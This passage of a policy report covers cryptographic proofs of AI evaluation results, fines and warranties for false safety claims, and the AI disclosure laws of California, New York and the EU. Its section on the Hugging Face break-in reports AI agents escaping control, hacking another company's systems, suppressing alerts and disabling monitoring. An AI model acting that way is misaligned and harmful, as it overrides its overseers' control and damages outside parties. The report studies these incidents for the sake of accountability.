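To make a proof, the developer rewrites the model's calculations as equations, and the checker tests these at random points. Two different cubic curves, for instance, meet at no more than three points. If a developer falsely claims that two such curves are the same, and the checker compares them at a point chosen at random from two billion, the claim has at most three chances in two billion of passing. The sumcheck method uses this idea to check a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of an AI model's work, consists of many such sums.

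Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but creating one takes far longer. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single step of a tiny language model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the computing requirements of newer systems.

| System | Model size, in parameters | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' system | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token |
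| DeepProve | 270 million | 0.7 to 0.9 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |

These systems use different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. At zkLLM's speed, proving the results of a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 2,048 tokens each would take about nine days on one GPU. Proving one FrontierMath attempt that used the 10 million tokens AISI allowed would take about 45 days, or a little over two days at Attestable's speed. A developer that had to prove every result would have a reason to give its model less time to work, and this kind of weak elicitation makes a safety test misleading.

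*Sable* (2026) generates proofs 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster GPU. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the model stays secret. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve, the most efficient complete system Song knew of, takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as a normal system takes to process the same prompt. Song also warns that such systems prove the work of a simplified, whole-number copy of the model, which may give different answers from the one customers use.

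Song's own system checks the model that actually runs, but only a random sample of its work. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of it. If half the work were faulty, a single random check would miss the problem half the time, and the chance of 105 independent checks all missing it would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁵.

This much caution guards against a developer creating proofs over and over and publishing one that passes by chance, just as it could publish the best of many test scores. Song calculates that even with 2⁶⁴ tries, the chance of a false proof passing is less than one in a trillion. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of the work would require 691 checks of each kind instead of 105, and about 6.6 times as much proving.

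### What a valid proof can't show

South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a model gets a high score because it has memorised the answers, the proof of that score is still valid. If a developer gives its model too few tools to score above 40% on a hacking test, it can still prove the 40% score. If the test has faulty questions, as SWE-bench Verified did, the proof shows that the developer applied the test's marking exactly, even where that marking is wrong.

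A proof of one result also doesn't show how many other results there were, unless the program puts every result in a public log. Even then, as with preregistration, the developer could practise on the questions in private first, so the evaluator would also need to keep them secret.

The public can't easily judge a test whose questions are secret, even with an attestation. Matching test fingerprints on two models' scores show that both models took the same test, but not whether it was any good. Outside reviewers could read the questions in confidence and publish their opinion of the test alongside its fingerprint. Readers would have to trust the reviewers' judgement, but they would know which test it was about.

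## Disclosure laws and penalties for false claims

Cryptographic proof covers only the result of a test. Governments can punish developers that lie, which is less precise but applies to other claims too. Milgrom's argument that sellers end up disclosing what they know assumes that they can hide data but never lie. That assumption is more plausible where lying carries heavy penalties.

### When lying costs more than it earns

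Suppose a developer would earn an extra $10 million by claiming that its model rarely makes serious errors. If the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and then a 50% chance that a regulator can prove it in court. A false claim has a 10% chance of leading to a fine, so it is profitable on average unless the fine is at least $100 million. Making the developer hand back the $10 million wouldn't deter it, because the developer would still keep the money nine times out of ten.

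If the fine is high enough, only developers whose claim is true will make it, and buyers can believe the claim without testing the model. Better detection lowers the fine needed. With an 80% chance of discovery and a 90% chance of proof, a fine of about $14 million is enough.

Courts also make mistakes, so a fine can be too large. If a true claim has a 1% chance of leading to a fine, an honest developer will stay silent once the fine exceeds $1 billion. Any fine between $100 million and $1 billion deters false claims without silencing honest developers. With poor evidence, a false claim might have a 3% chance of a fine and a true one 2%. The workable range then shrinks to between $333 million and $500 million, which a regulator would struggle to hit. Good test records therefore help honest developers as well as regulators.

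### An accuracy rate and an error rate

Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI model wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, where tossing a coin would average 50%. The commission said the underlying model worked well only on academic writing.

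At least four large Texas hospitals used software from Pieces Technologies that summarises patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that an AI model makes up). Texas's attorney general concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

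The claim that a detector is 98% accurate is far easier to check than Pieces' claim that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries. A detector that is right 53% of the time has practically no chance of judging 98 out of 100 texts correctly, so an afternoon of testing would expose the claim. To be 95% confident in Pieces' figure, a tester would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The tester would also have to know what Pieces meant by "severe". The settlement requires the company to explain how it defines and calculates such figures, or to have an independent auditor substantiate them.

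Neither company paid a fine. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, keep the evidence it relied on, and tell customers about the order. By the arithmetic above, a first false claim did these companies little harm beyond legal fees and bad publicity. Repeating it would be more expensive for Workado, because under the 2025 limits the commission could seek up to $53,088 for each violation of a final order.

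Investors can also sue over false claims. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) cite counts of American class actions over false or misleading statements to investors about AI: 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. They also examined more than 7,800 company filings that mentioned AI and found about two thirds overwhelmingly positive. Companies must have selected good news to some extent, though they may simply have had good news to report. Strauss and colleagues argue that disclosure about cryptocurrency and computer security improved after regulators brought prosecutions, and they want the same for AI.

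### Warranties and insurance

A developer can also accept a penalty voluntarily by offering a warranty, which promises to compensate customers if the product fails. Grossman's 1981 paper on silence also dealt with warranties. Suppose a failure costs a customer $10,000, and a good model fails 1% of its customers in a year while a bad one fails 10%. The warranty then costs the good model's developer an average of $100 per customer and the bad model's developer $1,000. If customers will pay $500 more for a model with a warranty, only the good model's developer gains by offering one.

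A customer claiming under a warranty has to prove that the product failed, but not that anyone lied. Several AI companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have made this kind of promise by agreeing to defend eligible customers against copyright claims over a model's output. A lawsuit is hard to miss, so both sides know when the promise applies. A promise covering leaks of private data would be worth less, because the customer may never learn of a leak. A warranty also doesn't protect outsiders whom the model harms, and a developer couldn't keep a promise to pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

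An insurer can back a promise that the developer couldn't afford to keep. Munich Re, for example, sells cover for AI systems that perform worse than their sellers guaranteed. Like the car insurers that fund crash tests, it has a reason to test what it insures. In the warranty example, a fair premium would be $100 per customer for the good model and $1,000 for the bad one. Customers could learn a lot from that difference, but insurers seldom publish what they charge. Insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful if the premium doesn't rise when its model gets worse.

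### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

Fines for false statements don't stop developers from withholding bad results. Requiring them to publish whatever they find would address this, but the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1994 that a duty to disclose also removes a reason to look for good results. Sellers who may keep bad results to themselves have a strong incentive to look for good ones, even stronger than the information is worth to society.

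In the earlier example of silent developers, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose a test costs 0.1. If developers may hide bad results, testing in secret always raises a developer's expected income by at least 0.125, which is more than the test costs, so all developers test and end up disclosing their results.

If developers must publish their test results and all of them obey, a developer that tests receives 0.5 on average, since good and bad results both come out, but pays 0.1 for the test. A developer that doesn't test also receives 0.5, because buyers know that it published nothing only because it didn't test. So no developer tests, and buyers get no information from a law meant to inform them.

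Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) finds that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers if firms already have information about the risks. But firms gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, which can make the voluntary rule better overall. The two rules have the same effect if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, because a firm then gains nothing from hiding a risk.

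In practice, a disclosure law wouldn't stop testing altogether, because developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before customers do. It would most discourage tests that could only bring bad news, including many tests of dangerous capabilities. A law can avoid this problem by requiring developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results.

### What California, New York and the European Union require

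California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly the same wording. Most of their duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

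The table relies on the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and on the RAISE Act as published by the New York State Senate.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests required | Those in the developer's own safety framework | Those in the developer's own safety framework | Evaluation by state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on the model |
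| Made public | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments at each release | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments at each release | A summary of the training data |
| Shown to officials | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; critical incidents within 72 hours | Test results on request; serious incidents without undue delay |
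| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

Developers whose models were already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, and registration for developers has opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that fails to register or to correct false information in its registration can be charged $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

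The two state laws let developers choose their own tests. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and can be fined for breaking it. This creates a duty to test, but a developer that promised three loosely described tests can't be fined for failing to run ten. The fines also give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. New York's law partly counters this by requiring developers to describe their methods "in detail".

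California requires developers to provide a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a company must report only when it does a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. This is the problem Polinsky and Shavell describe, in a law now in force. California's framework requirement reduces the problem because the framework must cover internal use, but the developer again decides how thoroughly.

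European law comes closer to the economists' remedy because it requires the evaluation itself. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and test it, whereas SB 53 gives California's officials reports but no right to test anything. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. California still has to build the means to do that verification, and the report recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

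Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send the Commission a safety report on each model, but they need to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, so European buyers see less than officials do. California law requires developers to publish a summary of their assessment results at every release. The summary can omit the test setup, and developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify what they removed.

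Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A false coding score therefore falls under ordinary consumer law, as Workado's claim did. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that has found a danger can't deny it in good faith, but one that never looked might be able to, unless a court decides that not looking was unreasonable.

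The fines were once much larger. Changes to California's SB 53 before it passed included adding the good-faith exemption and cutting the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the State Assembly. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour. If a lie has a 10% chance of leading to one maximum fine, California's law deters it only if it earns less than $100,000. The EU's maximum for the same developer would be $600 million, enough at the same odds to deter a lie worth up to $60 million. However, the EU's fines apply to breaches of the developer's duties and misleading answers to the Commission, and the AI Act has no general ban on overstating a model's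 safety to the public.

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which was an early test of the reporting rules. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models may have met the first two of these conditions, but it is doubtful that they showed materially increased catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

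OpenAI disclosed the incident even though SB 53 did not require it to. Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualified. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the gap a mistake.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face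 told it.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A claim of "98% accurate" can be tested against a set of texts, but people can disagree about what "robust" monitoring means. The attorney general does have figures on incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 to investigators and had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference could reflect concealment or a stricter standard for which incidents were worth publishing.

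California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged practices. How much that deters false claims depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 53 or so incidents missing from the public total, each defendant would owe about $130,000. Counting every misleading message to a customer could produce a far larger sum. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

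The lawsuit could also make developers less candid. Boone reports that the attorney general cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide it is safer not to do such research. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that no company is punished for finding a problem early.

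### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

These AI laws are all too new for anyone to measure their effects. The best-known evidence that compulsory disclosure works comes from restaurants. In January 1998, after a television exposé of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began converting its hygiene inspection scores into letter grades on cards for restaurants to display. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A.

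Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grade cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). After the cards were introduced, hygiene scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Scores rose even in cities that let owners decide whether to display the card. This fits the unravelling argument, because customers knew that every restaurant had a grade. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by 20%. For years, people cited that figure as proof that disclosure can save lives.

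*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, used more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses and found that the result didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grade cards were introduced. If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 to 125, they fall by 20% when they return to normal, with or without grade cards. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

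The reanalysis overturned the claim about illness but not the rise in hygiene scores. Those scores are weaker evidence of clean kitchens once a grade depends on them, because an inspector who would have given a restaurant 89 may find it easier to give 90 than to argue with the owner, much as Gujarat's auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit. Higher revenue for clean restaurants shows that customers read the cards, but they would have responded the same way to inflated grades.

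Los Angeles also had advantages that the AI laws lack. A public inspector visited each kitchen and scored it by a common standard, whereas California and New York ask developers to assess themselves by frameworks they wrote. Hospitals recorded the illnesses that the cards were meant to prevent, so researchers could eventually find the mistake. A similar study of SB 53 would need a count of AI incidents from before and after January 2026, including incidents at developers the law doesn't cover. California's first annual summary of reported incidents is due in January 2027, but it will be anonymised and might omit an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.
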